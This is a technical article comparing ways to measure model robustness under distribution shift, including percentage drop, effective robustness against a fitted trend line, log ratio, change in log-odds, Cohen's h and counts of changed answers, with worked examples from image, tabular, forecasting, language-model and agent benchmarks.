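| LSTM | 0.733 | 14 | 0.780 | 0.047 | 1.07 | 2 |
| FEDformer | 1.072 | 20 | 24.3 | 23.2 | 23 | 5 |
| Naive | 1.238 | 21 | 129.5 | 128.3 | 106 | 4 |

iTransformer, a neural network, ranks last for robustness and Naive ranks fourth. Yet iTransformer has the lower mean error on clean data and on faulted data, and its error rises by less. Its mean faulted error is lower than Naive's on each of the six datasets and at each of the five levels of severity. It ranks below Naive because its clean error is less than half as large, so the same faulted error counts as more than twice the growth.

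Ranking the 21 forecasters by the rise in MSE instead changes the correlation with clean rank from −0.544 to about 0.04. This recalculation also uses means instead of medians, because the published table gives only the mean rise. But the switch to means seems to explain little of the change, since ranking by the mean ratio still gives −0.48. Most of the negative correlation therefore seems to come from dividing by the clean error.

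The correlations for the separate faults support the same conclusion, since none is negative. They appear to compare clean error with faulted error, not with growth. Under time-warped shocks, the five most accurate forecasters have median growth of 6% to 15% and Naive has none, so ranking by growth could hardly produce a correlation of 0.93.

What survives is a weaker but still useful finding. Clean accuracy is a good guide to accuracy under the two milder faults and almost no guide under the two severe ones. It does not point towards the worst choice. (Neither iTransformer nor Naive would be much use after a severe fault anyway. LSTM, an older kind of neural network, has an average faulted error about a hundred times smaller than iTransformer's, and it does well on every measure of robustness in the table.)

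Zhao and colleagues warn that a model with a very small clean error can have a large ratio after only a modest rise. They give the example of N-BEATS and FEDformer, whose errors rise by similar amounts although N-BEATS has more than twice the mean ratio. They therefore report the rise, the ratio and the percentage growth side by side. They also rank robustness by the median because a few inflated ratios can't distort it. The median doesn't correct the problem for iTransformer, because its small clean error inflates all its growth figures.

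Their answer is stronger for the three foundation models, TimesFM, Chronos and Moirai. These models have the largest rises in MSE, between 152 and 165, as well as the largest ratios. Dividing by a small clean error can't explain why they also have the highest faulted errors on all six datasets, higher even than Naive's.

Some of the largest percentages come from squaring the errors. TimesFM's average MSE grows by about 31,400%. Taking the square root of both averages reduces the growth to about 1,680%, and its mean absolute error, which involves no squaring, grows by about 1,020%. The failure is severe on all three measures, but it looks much larger in MSE.

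A threshold based on the ratio has the same bias as the ranking. Zhao and colleagues call a result catastrophic if the faulted MSE is at least ten times the clean MSE. Given the models' average clean errors, N-BEATS would count as catastrophic at an MSE of 4.5, but Naive only at 12.4. Someone using a forecaster would do better with a fixed limit, such as the largest error that a power grid's reserves can absorb.

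### Fairer measures for regression

The table illustrates the alternatives on the Concrete dataset with half of the eight columns missing. It also includes a predictor that always outputs the mean strength.

| Model | Clean RMSE | Shifted RMSE | Growth in RMSE | Rise in standard deviations | Clean skill | Shifted skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 5.03 | 13.23 | 163% | 0.48 | 0.71 | 0.23 |
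| CatBoost | 3.94 | 13.73 | 249% | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.20 |
| MLP | 14.14 | 15.67 | 11% | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Always the mean | 17.12 | 17.12 | 0% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| TabTransformer | 17.70 | 17.66 | −0.2% | 0.00 | −0.03 | −0.03 |

The shifted RMSE is the simplest measure and the right one for choosing a model. An engineer who expects to lose half the columns should use XGBoost or CatBoost, both based on decision trees, even though their error grows by a very large percentage.

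The rise in error, measured in standard deviations, is the shifted error minus the clean error, divided by σ. For CatBoost, this is (13.73 − 3.94) / 17.12 = 0.57. Dividing by σ removes the units, so a rise in megapascals and a rise in bicycle rentals can go in the same column. Every model on a dataset has the same denominator, so a small clean error doesn't inflate the result. But a model that has learned nothing still gets a rise of zero, which counts as perfect robustness.

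Skill compares a model's error with that of a predictor that ignores the inputs:

skill = 1 − model's error / reference predictor's error

R² is the same calculation with squared errors, so skill has the same scale, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than the reference. When the reference always predicts the mean and σ stays the same, the fall in skill equals the rise in error measured in standard deviations. For example, CatBoost's skill falls by 0.57, from 0.77 to 0.20. Reporting the clean and shifted skill therefore covers both accuracy and stability.

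The share of skill kept has the same weakness as the share of above-floor accuracy kept. CatBoost keeps 26% and the MLP 49%, but TabTransformer would appear to keep 93%, because its skill is slightly below zero both with and without the shift.

*Distribution Shift Aware Neural Tabular Learning* (Ying, Gong and colleagues, 2025) uses a skill score based on absolute errors for regression, so its regression results can be shown beside its F1 scores for classification, with higher values better in both. The regression scores range from 0.014 to 0.743, so a percentage drop would be erratic at the lower end. The paper also reports 1 − MAE (mean absolute error) and 1 − MSE (mean squared error), which are less helpful because they depend on the target's units.

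The reference predictor needs to be scored on the shifted data too, since that data may be easier or harder to predict. Suppose a model's RMSE stays at 5 while the target's standard deviation falls from 10 to 6. The growth in error is zero, but skill falls from 0.50 to 0.17 because the RMSE of predicting the mean has dropped from 10 to 6.

Navarro and colleagues give a real example, in which the held-back scenes have simpler roads than the training scenes. On the held-back scenes, the naive predictor's error at the end of the predicted path fell by 4%, while Wayformer's grew by 8%. Wayformer's skill relative to the naive predictor fell from 0.62 to 0.57. The 8% growth probably understates Wayformer's difficulty with unfamiliar roads, since the scenes were easier for the naive predictor, which doesn't use the map.

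A fault can also increase the reference's error. In *TS-Fault*, Naive copies the last reading even if that reading is wrong. N-BEATS's skill relative to Naive, measured in MSE, rises from 0.64 on clean data to 0.83 on faulted data, although its own error becomes 48 times as large. A better reference for faulty inputs is one that the fault doesn't affect.

For time series, the mean absolute scaled error (MASE) has such a reference. It divides a forecaster's mean absolute error by the average error of a naive one-step forecast on the training data. Suppose a series changes by 2 units on average from one reading to the next. If a fault raises forecaster A's mean absolute error from 1 to 3, its MASE rises from 0.5 to 1.5. If forecaster B's error rises from 4 to 4.4, its MASE rises from 2.0 to 2.2. A's error grew by 200% and B's by 10%, but A's forecasts are still more accurate.

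MASE loses this advantage when reported as percentage growth, because the fixed denominator cancels and leaves the percentage growth in mean absolute error. Reporting the two MASE values or their difference is better. A MASE above 1 doesn't necessarily mean that a long-range forecast is poor, since the reference forecast predicts only one step ahead. For data with a strong daily or yearly cycle, the usual reference repeats the value from one cycle earlier.

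The mean of the training data is an obvious reference for a table of concrete samples, but the choice is harder when predicting how road users move. Navarro and colleagues considered assuming that everyone keeps moving at a constant velocity, which is easy to understand but so inaccurate that it makes differences between models less informative. They instead used a small trained network, which is a more demanding comparison but makes a skill of zero harder to interpret.

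## Comparing each model with what its clean accuracy predicts

Another way to judge a model's shifted score is to compare it with what other models of the same clean accuracy score on the shifted data. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* calls the difference effective robustness:

effective robustness = shifted accuracy − shifted accuracy predicted from clean accuracy

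The prediction comes from a trend line through the scores of a reference group of ordinary models. A typical model has an effective robustness of zero. A positive value means the model did better on the shifted data than its clean accuracy predicts.

The paper introduces the idea with two invented models. The first falls from 80% to 75%, and the second from 90% to 76%. Suppose that ordinary models follow the line

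shifted accuracy = 1.1 × clean accuracy − 20

with both accuracies in percent. An ordinary model with a clean accuracy of 80% would then score 68% under the shift, and one with 90% would score 79%. The first model's effective robustness is 75 − 68 = +7 points, and the second's is 76 − 79 = −3 points. The second model is still marginally the better choice for the shifted data. Effective robustness is more useful to a researcher who wants to know whether a training method improved robustness or just raised accuracy everywhere.

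### Why models on one line have different percentage drops

The percentage drop ranks this pair the same way, at 6.3% and 15.6%. But it also gives different scores to models that perform exactly as their clean accuracy predicts. On the same line, a model with a clean accuracy of 60% falls to 46%, a drop of 23%, and a model with 90% falls to 79%, a drop of 12%. Both have an effective robustness of zero, but the percentage drop makes the less accurate model look about twice as fragile.

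The reason is clear if we write the line as shifted = *a* + *b* × clean, with accuracies as proportions. The drop is then:

(clean − *a* − *b* × clean) / clean = 1 − *b* − *a* / clean

In the example, *a* is −0.20 and *b* is 1.1, so the drop is 0.20 / clean − 0.1. The drop is the same for every model on the line only if *a* is zero. A negative *a* makes weaker models look worse, whereas a positive *a* makes stronger models look worse, as with the floor effect.

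The other measures have the same limitation, but each stays constant along a different kind of line, listed in this table.

| Measure | Constant if the line | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Points lost | has a slope of 1 | 60% to 50% and 90% to 80%, both 10 points |
| Percentage drop | passes through 0% on both tests | 60% to 48% and 90% to 72%, both 20% |
| Growth in errors | passes through 100% on both tests | 60% to 50% and 90% to 87.5%, both 25% |
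| Share of above-floor accuracy kept | passes through the floor on both tests | 60% to 55% and 90% to 70% with a floor of 50%, both 50% |

Choosing one of these measures therefore means choosing a line in advance. With effective robustness, the line comes from the data.

### The same problem in clinical trials

Patients enter a trial with different levels of pain or blood pressure, much as models start with different accuracies. *The use of percentage change from baseline as an outcome in a controlled trial is statistically inefficient* (Vickers, 2001) used simulated trials to compare four ways to analyse the results: the final score, the change, the percentage change and analysis of covariance. Analysis of covariance fits a line that predicts each patient's final score from the starting score, then estimates how far the treatment moves patients off that line. It was the most likely of the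 four to detect a real effect, with percentage change the least likely.

Vickers advises against analysing percentage change at all. Researchers who want to report a percentage can do the adjusted analysis first and convert the result at the average starting score. The same conversion works for models. At a clean accuracy of 75%, the line above predicts a shifted accuracy of 62.5%, a drop of 16.7%. The first model, 7 points above the line, would have a shifted accuracy of 69.5%, a drop of 7.3%. The second, 3 points below the line, would have 59.5%, a drop of 20.7%. This assumes that each model would be as far from the line at 75% as it is at its own clean accuracy.

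Researchers don't assign training methods to models at random, as they do treatments in a randomized trial, so a model may lie above the line because of its training data or size rather than the method under study.

### Fitting the line

The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a reference group of ordinary models with a wide range of clean accuracies. For ImageNet, this meant models with no special robustness training and no extra training data.
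2. Score each of them on both test sets.
3. Transform all the accuracies with the logit, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), or the very similar probit, which is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution.
4. Fit a straight line to the transformed accuracies.
5. Use the line to predict the shifted accuracy of the model under study, convert the prediction back to a percentage and subtract it from the model's actual shifted accuracy.

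Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, write the prediction as:

predicted shifted accuracy = expit(*w* × logit(clean accuracy) + *c*)

Here *w* and *c* are the slope and intercept of the line, and expit(*z*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*z*)) reverses the logit.

The transformation matters because accuracy can't go below 0% or above 100%, but a straight line can. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* gives untransformed lines of 1.11 × clean − 20.2 for ImageNet and 1.69 × clean − 72.7 for CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 line predicts a shifted accuracy below 0% for any model with a clean accuracy below 43%.

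The paper lists both scores for eight representative ImageNet models, enough for a small worked example. A least-squares fit to the eight gives *w* = 0.958 and *c* = −0.532. AlexNet's clean accuracy of 56.5% has a logit of 0.261, so its predicted logit is 0.958 × 0.261 − 0.532 = −0.282, which corresponds to an accuracy of 43.0%. AlexNet actually scored 44.0%, so its effective robustness is +1.0 percentage point. The table shows five of the eight models. VGG-19 BN is a variant of VGG-19, and the Fisher vector model uses a method from before neural networks became dominant in the field.

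| Model | Clean accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Percentage drop | Effective robustness, published straight line | Effective robustness, logit line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 12.9% | +0.4 | −0.5 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 14.4% | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| VGG-19 BN | 74.2% | 61.9% | 16.6% | −0.3 | +0.1 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 22.1% | +1.5 | +1.0 |
| Fisher vectors | 35.1% | 24.1% | 31.3% | +5.3 | −0.5 |

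The percentage drops range from 13% to 31%, but every model is within about a point of the logit line. Each shifted accuracy has a margin of error of about a point too, so these models are equally robust as far as anyone can tell. The Fisher vector model looks unusually robust only on the untransformed line, which is too low for weak models. (As the only very weak model of the eight, it also had a strong pull on the logit line. But the original study, with many more models, likewise found that the probit gave a better fit across the whole range.)

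A trend line also helps account for the difficulty of a new test set. ImageNetV2 has three versions, which differ in how strongly people agreed with the labels. Average accuracy fell by 11.8 points on one version and by 3.2 on another, and it rose by 2.1 on the third, but the models' accuracies lay close to a line on all three. Harder photographs lower the whole line, so they don't count against any particular model.

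A researcher with only a few kinds of model can fill out the reference group with partly trained versions of them, at least for shifts like the one from CIFAR-10 to a replica of it. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) scored 1,060 models on both datasets. Methods as different as nearest neighbours and modern neural networks fell on one line, which explained 99.7% of the variance in transformed shifted accuracy. Training a model for less time, or on as little as 1% of the data, only moved it along this line.

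### Above the line but less accurate

The slopes of 1.7 on CIFAR-10 and 1.1 on ImageNet mean that more accurate models lost fewer points. A new method could therefore appear to improve robustness just by improving accuracy. To separate the two effects, *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* assembled 204 ImageNet models and fitted its lines to the 78 ordinary ones.

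On shifts that involve real, unaltered photographs, most robustness methods of the time left models on or near the line. Training on more varied data was the main exception, but it did not help consistently. A network trained on 11,000 image classes instead of 1,000 had an effective robustness of +2.1 points on ImageNetV2, but another trained on 300 million images had −0.2.

A model can also be above the line and still be nearly useless. One ResNet-50 in the collection, trained on blurred images, had an effective robustness of +1.3 points on ImageNetV2, compared with −0.8 for an ordinary ResNet-50. But its clean accuracy was 31.9%, and the ordinary model's was 76.1%. The paper therefore adds a second measure, relative robustness:

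relative robustness = shifted accuracy with the intervention − shifted accuracy of the same model without it

A worthwhile intervention should have both effective and relative robustness above zero. Adversarial training often failed to achieve this on ImageNet-Vid-Robust, which tests whether a classifier stays right across neighbouring frames of a video. The adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of +6.7 points. Those based on ResNet-50 averaged +4.3, but their relative robustness averaged −8.5, meaning they were right less often on the shifted frames than an ordinary ResNet-50. Training a ResNet-50 on JPEG-compressed images worked better on a different set of video frames, with an effective robustness of +5.4 points and a relative robustness of +6.3.

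The robustness methods that lowered clean accuracy in Gardner and colleagues' tabular tests are probably another example. Their accuracy on shifted data mostly stayed about the same, so they would fall above a line fitted to the standard models, but a user would gain nothing from them.

Relative robustness needs a base model, and there isn't always an obvious one. A reviewer of *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* asked what to compare against when the intervention is a new architecture.

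### Why the lines appear

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* offers a simple model that produces such lines. Each image has a difficulty, and difficulties follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each classifier has a skill *s*, and its chance of getting an image right is Φ(*s* − difficulty), where Φ is the normal cumulative distribution. Averaging over all the images gives:

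accuracy = Φ((*s* − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

The probit of accuracy is therefore a linear function of skill on any test set, so the probits from two test sets are linear functions of each other. If σ is 1 on both sets and the shift raises the average difficulty by 0.5, every probit falls by 0.5 / √2, or 0.35. A clean accuracy of 60% falls to 46%, and 90% falls to 82%. The percentage drops are 23% and 9%, even though the two classifiers differ only in skill. The paper presents this as an illustration, not as the true explanation.

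In *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, Mania and Sra (2020) proved a more general result. Models must fall close to a line if stronger models correctly classify nearly every example that weaker ones do and the shift is not too large. The first condition holds well on ImageNet. For any two of 66 models, the weaker one was right and the stronger one wrong on fewer than 9% of photographs, and usually on fewer than 5%.

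Neither condition is enough alone. Mania and Sra give an example of three models with clean accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%, where each stronger model gets right everything the weaker ones do. Under a large enough shift, the same models could score 50%, 90% and 90%.

### When there is no straight line

Some shifts produce no usable trend. Miller and colleagues trained classifiers to find tumours in tissue images, then tested them on images from a new hospital. Models with a clean accuracy of 95% had shifted accuracies from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. Clean accuracy predicts almost nothing here, so effective robustness would be little more than the shifted score minus an arbitrary number. In a test on wildlife photographs from new cameras, models first trained on ImageNet followed one line and models trained from scratch followed another, so which models look robust depends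 on the reference group.

Other trends are curved. In *Accuracy on the Curve*, Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023) trained 500 models on each of several datasets in which one group made up most of the examples, then tested them on equal numbers from both groups. In one dataset, most cats were indoors and most dogs outdoors. Shifted accuracy followed an upward-bending curve, which bent more sharply when the training data contained a misleading association like this one. A straight line fitted to such a curve passes above the models in the middle and below those at the ends, so the middle models would look fragile only because of their position on the curve.

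Liang and colleagues also found ranges where models that did better on the majority did worse on the minority. Suppose the majority makes up 90% of the clean test and 50% of the shifted one. If a change to a model raises its majority accuracy from 90% to 96% but lowers its minority accuracy from 50% to 30%, its clean accuracy rises from 86% to 89.4%, while its shifted accuracy falls from 70% to 63%.

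The way a test set was built can also bend the trend. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified. Models with lower clean accuracy than ResNet-50 score close to the 0.5% expected from guessing, while above ResNet-50's accuracy each extra percentage point of clean accuracy brings at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* therefore fits one line below ResNet-50's accuracy and another above it. One reviewer objected that the paper gives no rule for choosing the shape of the trend on a future dataset, but another thought it reasonable to expect researchers to look at their results first. A scatter plot of the reference models is the easiest way to do that, and it belongs next to any report of effective robustness.

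### Models with different training data

Another difficulty is that one model's clean data may be shifted data for another. Shi and colleagues compared standard ImageNet classifiers with CLIP models that had learned from YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs, using ImageNetV2 as the shifted test. When ImageNet was the clean test, the CLIP models were generally above the ImageNet models' line. When the clean test was made from YFCC, the ImageNet models were mostly above the CLIP models' line.

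Each group seemed more robust when the clean test came from the other group's training data. A model tends to score lower on unfamiliar data, so the line predicts a lower shifted accuracy for it, which is easier to exceed.

The solution of Shi and colleagues is to predict from both clean scores at once:

logit(predicted shifted accuracy) = *w*₁ × logit(clean accuracy 1) + *w*₂ × logit(clean accuracy 2) + *c*

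This fits a plane instead of a line. The fit improved most when ImageNet was compared with LAION, another captioned collection, and the shifted test was made up of paintings, sculptures and other renditions. In that case, the share of variance explained rose from 22% to 98%. Averaged over four shifted tests, the effective robustness of the LAION models fell from +6.0 points to zero.

Those models were among the ones used to fit the plane, so their effective robustness would probably have moved somewhat towards zero anyway. Better evidence comes from CLIP models that other researchers had trained on LAION and that were not used in the fit. On the renditions, their effective robustness fell from +39.8 points to +7.5. Most, though perhaps not all, of their apparent robustness came from the choice of clean test.

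The method requires knowing what every model trained on, so it can't be used on models whose developers keep their training data private. It also requires enough models to fit a plane, so Shi and colleagues trained many of theirs on mixtures of the two datasets.

### Language models, agents and tables in 2026

Some recent work compares models with what their accuracy predicts but calculates the prediction without a reference group. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* compares each language model's consistency over 24 versions of a question with a random baseline that depends on the model's accuracy. A model with an independent 97% chance of answering each version correctly would get all 24 right for only 48% of questions. At 80% accuracy, the figure is below 1%. The models beat the baseline by an average of 43 percentage points on IMDB and 63 on BoolQ. This shows that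 they are more consistent than chance, but the baseline is easy to beat, and the comparison doesn't show which models are more consistent than others of the same accuracy.

For tabular data, Gardner and colleagues report a correlation of 0.81 between clean and shifted accuracy, but they pool results from 15 tasks, each with a different shift. A model's distance from a single line fitted to all 15 tasks would mostly reflect the task, so each task needs its own line.

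Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, plotted each task separately for up to nine pretrained models on three of these datasets. They conclude that no model was consistently above or below the trend, but they did not fit a trend line, and the data may not support one. On HELOC, the clean ROC-AUCs all lie between 0.70 and 0.74, and each has a standard error of about 0.03 because it comes from only 278 rows. They also say that every model got worse, which is inconsistent with some negative gaps they report.

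In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) give enough data to try the method on current AI agents. They tested ten models on 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks, then on 12 altered versions of each task, with changes such as a missing detail in the user's request or a false description of a tool. They report each drop as a percentage of the clean score, on the grounds that weak models could otherwise look robust just because their scores have little room to fall.

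On Toolathlon, which tests the use of software tools, a logit line with *w* = 1.39 and *c* = −0.02 explains 95% of the variance between the ten models. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Clean score | Shifted score | Percentage drop | Predicted shifted score | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 34.0 | 29.7 | 12.6% | 28.2 | +1.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 32.0 | 28.3 | 11.6% | 25.7 | +2.6 |
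| Kimi-K3 | 32.0 | 23.0 | 28.1% | 25.7 | −2.7 |
| GLM-5.1 | 24.0 | 18.7 | 22.1% | 16.6 | +2.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 16.0 | 7.1 | 55.6% | 9.0 | −1.9 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 12.0 | 7.1 | 40.8% | 5.8 | +1.3 |

Dividing by the clean score overcorrects here. The line predicts a drop of 17% for a model with a clean score of 34 and 51% for one with a clean score of 12, so much of the spread in the percentage drops comes from the clean scores. Qwen3.8-Max has the third-largest percentage drop of the ten models but did slightly better than the line predicts. Kimi-K3 has a middling percentage drop but the lowest effective robustness. These results aren't enough to rank the models, since one more success in 25 clean tasks would raise a clean score by 4 points.

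The other benchmark, APEX-Agents, covers professional work in banking, consulting and law. A logit line explains only 48% of the variance, mainly because DeepSeek-V4-Flash fell from 88.0 to 47.0. Leaving that model out of the reference group raises the explained variance to 80% and changes the other models' effective robustness. For example, GPT-5.6-Sol's falls from +11.5 points to +3.5, although its scores don't change.

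## Measures that do not divide by the clean score

Computing effective robustness requires a reference group, which someone comparing two models may not have. The log ratio, the change in log-odds and Cohen's h require only each model's clean and shifted scores, and all three are negative when the score falls. Counting the answers that changed requires results for each test item, but it shows gains and losses that overall scores do not.

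### The log ratio

log ratio = ln(shifted score / clean score)

A fall in accuracy from 80% to 60% is a 25% drop, but a rise from 60% back to 80% is a 33% increase. The log ratios are −0.288 and +0.288, so a fall and its reversal cancel out. The percentage drops for the earlier pair of opposite changes averaged −306%, while their log ratios average zero.

Log ratios also add up over successive changes. If one sensor fault lowers accuracy from 80% to 60% and a second lowers it to 45%, each causes a 25% drop, but the total drop is 44%, not 50%. The log ratio is −0.2877 for each step and −0.5754 for both together. Törnqvist, Vartia and Vartia (1980), in *How Should Relative Changes Be Measured?*, proved that no other measure of relative change adds up in this way and also matches the ordinary percentage for small changes. They also showed that the log ratio equals the change divided by the logarithmic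 mean of the two scores, which is 69.5 for a fall from 80 to 60.

A log ratio multiplied by 100 can be read as a "log-percent". A 1% drop is −1.005 log-percent, but a 50% drop is −69.3. According to *New relevance and significance measures to replace p-values*, 100 log-percent corresponds to a rise of 171% or a fall of 63%. The percentage drop, as a proportion, is 1 − *e*^(log ratio).

Because this conversion is exact, the log ratio always ranks two models in the same order as the percentage drop. It helps when averaging results, especially if some scores rise, but it does not fix the problem of a clean score near zero. It is undefined if the clean score is zero and minus infinity if only the shifted score is zero. It hardly changes when the scores are near 100%.

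### The change in log-odds

change in log-odds = ln(shifted / (1 − shifted)) − ln(clean / (1 − clean))

A model with an accuracy of 0.80 on clean data gives four right answers for every wrong one, so its odds of a right answer are 4. If its accuracy falls to 0.75 under the shift, the odds are 3. The change in log-odds is ln(3 / 4) = −0.29, which means the shift multiplied the odds by 0.75.

The log-odds of 1% and 99% are −4.60 and +4.60, as a table in *Use of logit transformation within statistical analyses of experimental results* shows. Counting errors instead of right answers therefore changes only the sign of the result. This removes the choice between percentage drop and growth in errors, because the change in log-odds combines the two:

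change in log-odds = log ratio of accuracies − log ratio of error rates

For the fall from 80% to 75%, this is −0.065 − 0.223 = −0.288. Nearly all of the change comes from the first term when accuracy is low and from the second when it is high.

Log-odds grow in magnitude without limit as a score approaches 0% or 100%, and the change in log-odds is undefined if either score is exactly 0% or 100%. A common fix adds half an item to the counts of right and wrong answers, but the result then depends on the size of the test. A fall from 2% to 0% gives a change of −2.2 on a test of 200 items and −4.4 on a test of 2,000.

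### Cohen's h

h = 2 arcsin √shifted − 2 arcsin √clean

The scores are again proportions and the angles are in radians. Cohen's h is defined for every pair of scores from 0 to 1 and ranges from −π to π. Like the change in log-odds, it has the same size whether it is computed from accuracy or from error rate.

The arcsine transformation accounts for how sampling error changes with accuracy. On a test of a given length, accuracy varies by chance most around 50% and least near 0% and 100%. The transformation stretches the ends of the scale to even this out, so falls with the same h are about equally easy to detect. In an example from Ackerman and colleagues, a fall from 100% to 80% has the same h as a fall from 80% to about 36%.

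With two separate tests of *n* items each, the standard error of h is about √(2/*n*), or 0.1 for 200 items. For a fall with an h of −0.12, each test would need about 530 items for a 95% interval to exclude zero. So h is best read as a measure of how easy the fall is to detect, not of how much harm it does.

### Where the three disagree

| Accuracy | Percentage drop | Log ratio | Change in log-odds | Cohen's h |
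|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% to 75% | 6.25% | −0.065 | −0.29 | −0.12 |
| 60% to 55% | 8.33% | −0.087 | −0.20 | −0.10 |
| 4% to 2% | 50% | −0.69 | −0.71 | −0.12 |
| 99.9% to 99.0% | 0.9% | −0.009 | −2.31 | −0.14 |

The fall from 60% is larger than the fall from 80% by log ratio, but smaller by h and log-odds. A fall from 80% to 75% is equivalent to a fall from 60% to 56.3% by log ratio, 54.1% by h or 52.9% by log-odds.

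Of the first three falls, the one from 4% to 2% is by far the largest on the log ratio and the change in log-odds, but on h it is about the same size as the fall from 80% to 75%. In the last row, failures become ten times as common, which gives a large change in log-odds but a log ratio close to zero. For a very reliable system, the change in log-odds is the most useful of the three measures.

None of these measures corrects for guessing. On a two-class task, a model that falls from 90% to 50% accuracy has a log-odds change of −2.20, and one that falls from 55% to 50% has a change of −0.20, though both end at the accuracy expected from random guessing.

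### Cohen's h in a test of language models

Ackerman and colleagues tried h on seven language models from 2024 and earlier, using PopQA, BoolQ and SIGA (a set of statements to classify as abusive or not towards a social group). For each question, they calculated h between the score on the original wording and the average score on its variants, then divided by π so that the result lies between −1 and 1. They averaged these values over all questions, once with their signs and once as absolute values.

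| Model and dataset | Original accuracy | Accuracy on variants | Average h / π | Average size of h / π |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, PopQA | 37% | 33% | −0.04 | 0.15 |
| Granite-Chat, SIGA | 71% | 67% | −0.04 | 0.18 |
| Flan-T5-XXL, PopQA | 13% | 13% | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Flan-UL2, BoolQ | 97% | 95% | −0.04 | 0.04 |

Over the 21 combinations of model and dataset, the signed averages lie between −0.07 and 0.00, but the unsigned ones lie between 0.04 and 0.18. Many answers changed in both directions, and the gains offset most of the losses. The models ran at a temperature of zero, which removes deliberate randomness, so the wording probably caused nearly all of these changes. Flan-UL2 on BoolQ is an exception because it had few wrong answers to correct, so almost all its changes were losses.

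According to Ackerman and colleagues, an advantage of h is that it comes with labels for its size. Before division by π, a value from 0.01 to 0.2 is "very small", up to 0.5 "small", up to 0.8 "medium" and up to 1.2 "large". They suggest that a user might call a model non-robust if its average is "small" or worse. But the labels are general statistical conventions and don't reflect how serious a mistake is. All four falls in the previous table are "very small", including the one that makes failures ten times as common.

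The labels fit single questions even less well. A question's original score is either 0 or 1, and h stretches differences most at these ends of the scale. If a model answers the original question correctly and gets one of five variants wrong, h is −0.93, which counts as a "large" change.

In newer models, too, gains on some questions offset losses on others. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment with meaningless words, Mistral Large 3 lost only 3.0 points overall on GPQA, a graduate-level science test, but its accuracy on the worst-affected tenth of questions fell by an average of 53.2 points. The affected questions also differed from model to model. On MMLU-Pro, the correlation between pairs of models' changes in accuracy on each question averaged zero, so a user can't find the questions that affect one model by testing another.

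### Counting the answers that changed

When the clean and shifted tests use the same items, each item falls into one of four groups: right both times, wrong both times, right then wrong, or wrong then right. The table shows three invented models on 1,000 questions.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on clean data | 700 | 700 | 300 |
| Right then wrong | 50 | 140 | 60 |
| Wrong then right | 10 | 100 | 20 |
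| Right on shifted data | 660 | 660 | 260 |
| Percentage drop | 5.7% | 5.7% | 13.3% |
| Share of right answers lost | 7.1% | 20% | 20% |
| Share of all items that changed | 6% | 24% | 8% |

As in the earlier example of the failed sensor, A and B have equal drops but lost different shares of their right answers. Someone who had checked which questions the model could handle, and relied on it for those, would be much better off with A.

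The counts also show how precise the net loss is. If *b* items go from right to wrong and *c* from wrong to right, out of *n*, then:

standard error of points lost = 100 × √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² / *n*) / *n*

Both models lost 4 points, but the standard error is 0.8 points for A and 1.5 for B. The 95% intervals are 2.5 to 5.5 points for A and 1.0 to 7.0 for B.

Researchers who compress language models have studied these counts closely. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, called the changes "flips" and found many of them even when a compressed model was about as accurate as the original. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, collected 1,707 comparisons from published results. The median share of items that changed was about five times the median net change in accuracy. In 128 of the 145 comparisons where the two accuracies were identical,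 the models got different items right. The same arithmetic applies to distribution shift, where the data changes instead of the model.

Singh recommends reporting the share of items that changed beside the net change, and gives a formula for the number of items needed to show that two accuracies differ by less than a chosen margin. For an 80% chance of success when the true difference is zero:

items needed = (1.645 + 0.842)² × share of items that changed / margin²

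One pair of compressed models differed by 0.58 points on 1,000 questions, but 17.7% of the items had changed. Showing that the two were within 2 points of each other would take about 2,730 questions, or about 930 if 6% of items had changed, as with model A.

Papers differ in which answer changes they count. *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026) counts every change, including a change from one wrong answer to another. After one kind of rewording, Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1-Nano both changed about 19.5% of their answers, but Qwen2.5-7B lost 6 points of accuracy and GPT-4.1-Nano lost 8. According to the paper, Qwen2.5-7B lost less because it switched between wrong answers more often.

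### Looking only at the answers that were right

Kondrup, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *StabilityBench*, report the degradation rate, the share of initially right answers that become wrong. They tested nine models from the GPT-5, Gemini and Mistral families on mathematics, health and safety questions. They added a distraction to each question, such as a wrong suggestion, a follow-up of "Are you sure?" or a loosely related fact. Every model family had degradation rates above 15% for each type of distraction on at least some tests.

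Part of that loss may be variation from run to run, as with the agents that received bad advice, because the models ran at a temperature of 0.7. Kondrup and colleagues averaged over five runs, which makes the rate more precise but doesn't remove the variation's contribution to it. The AIME mathematics results also rest on only 15 problems, so if a model solves 12 of them and then loses one, its degradation rate is 8.3%.

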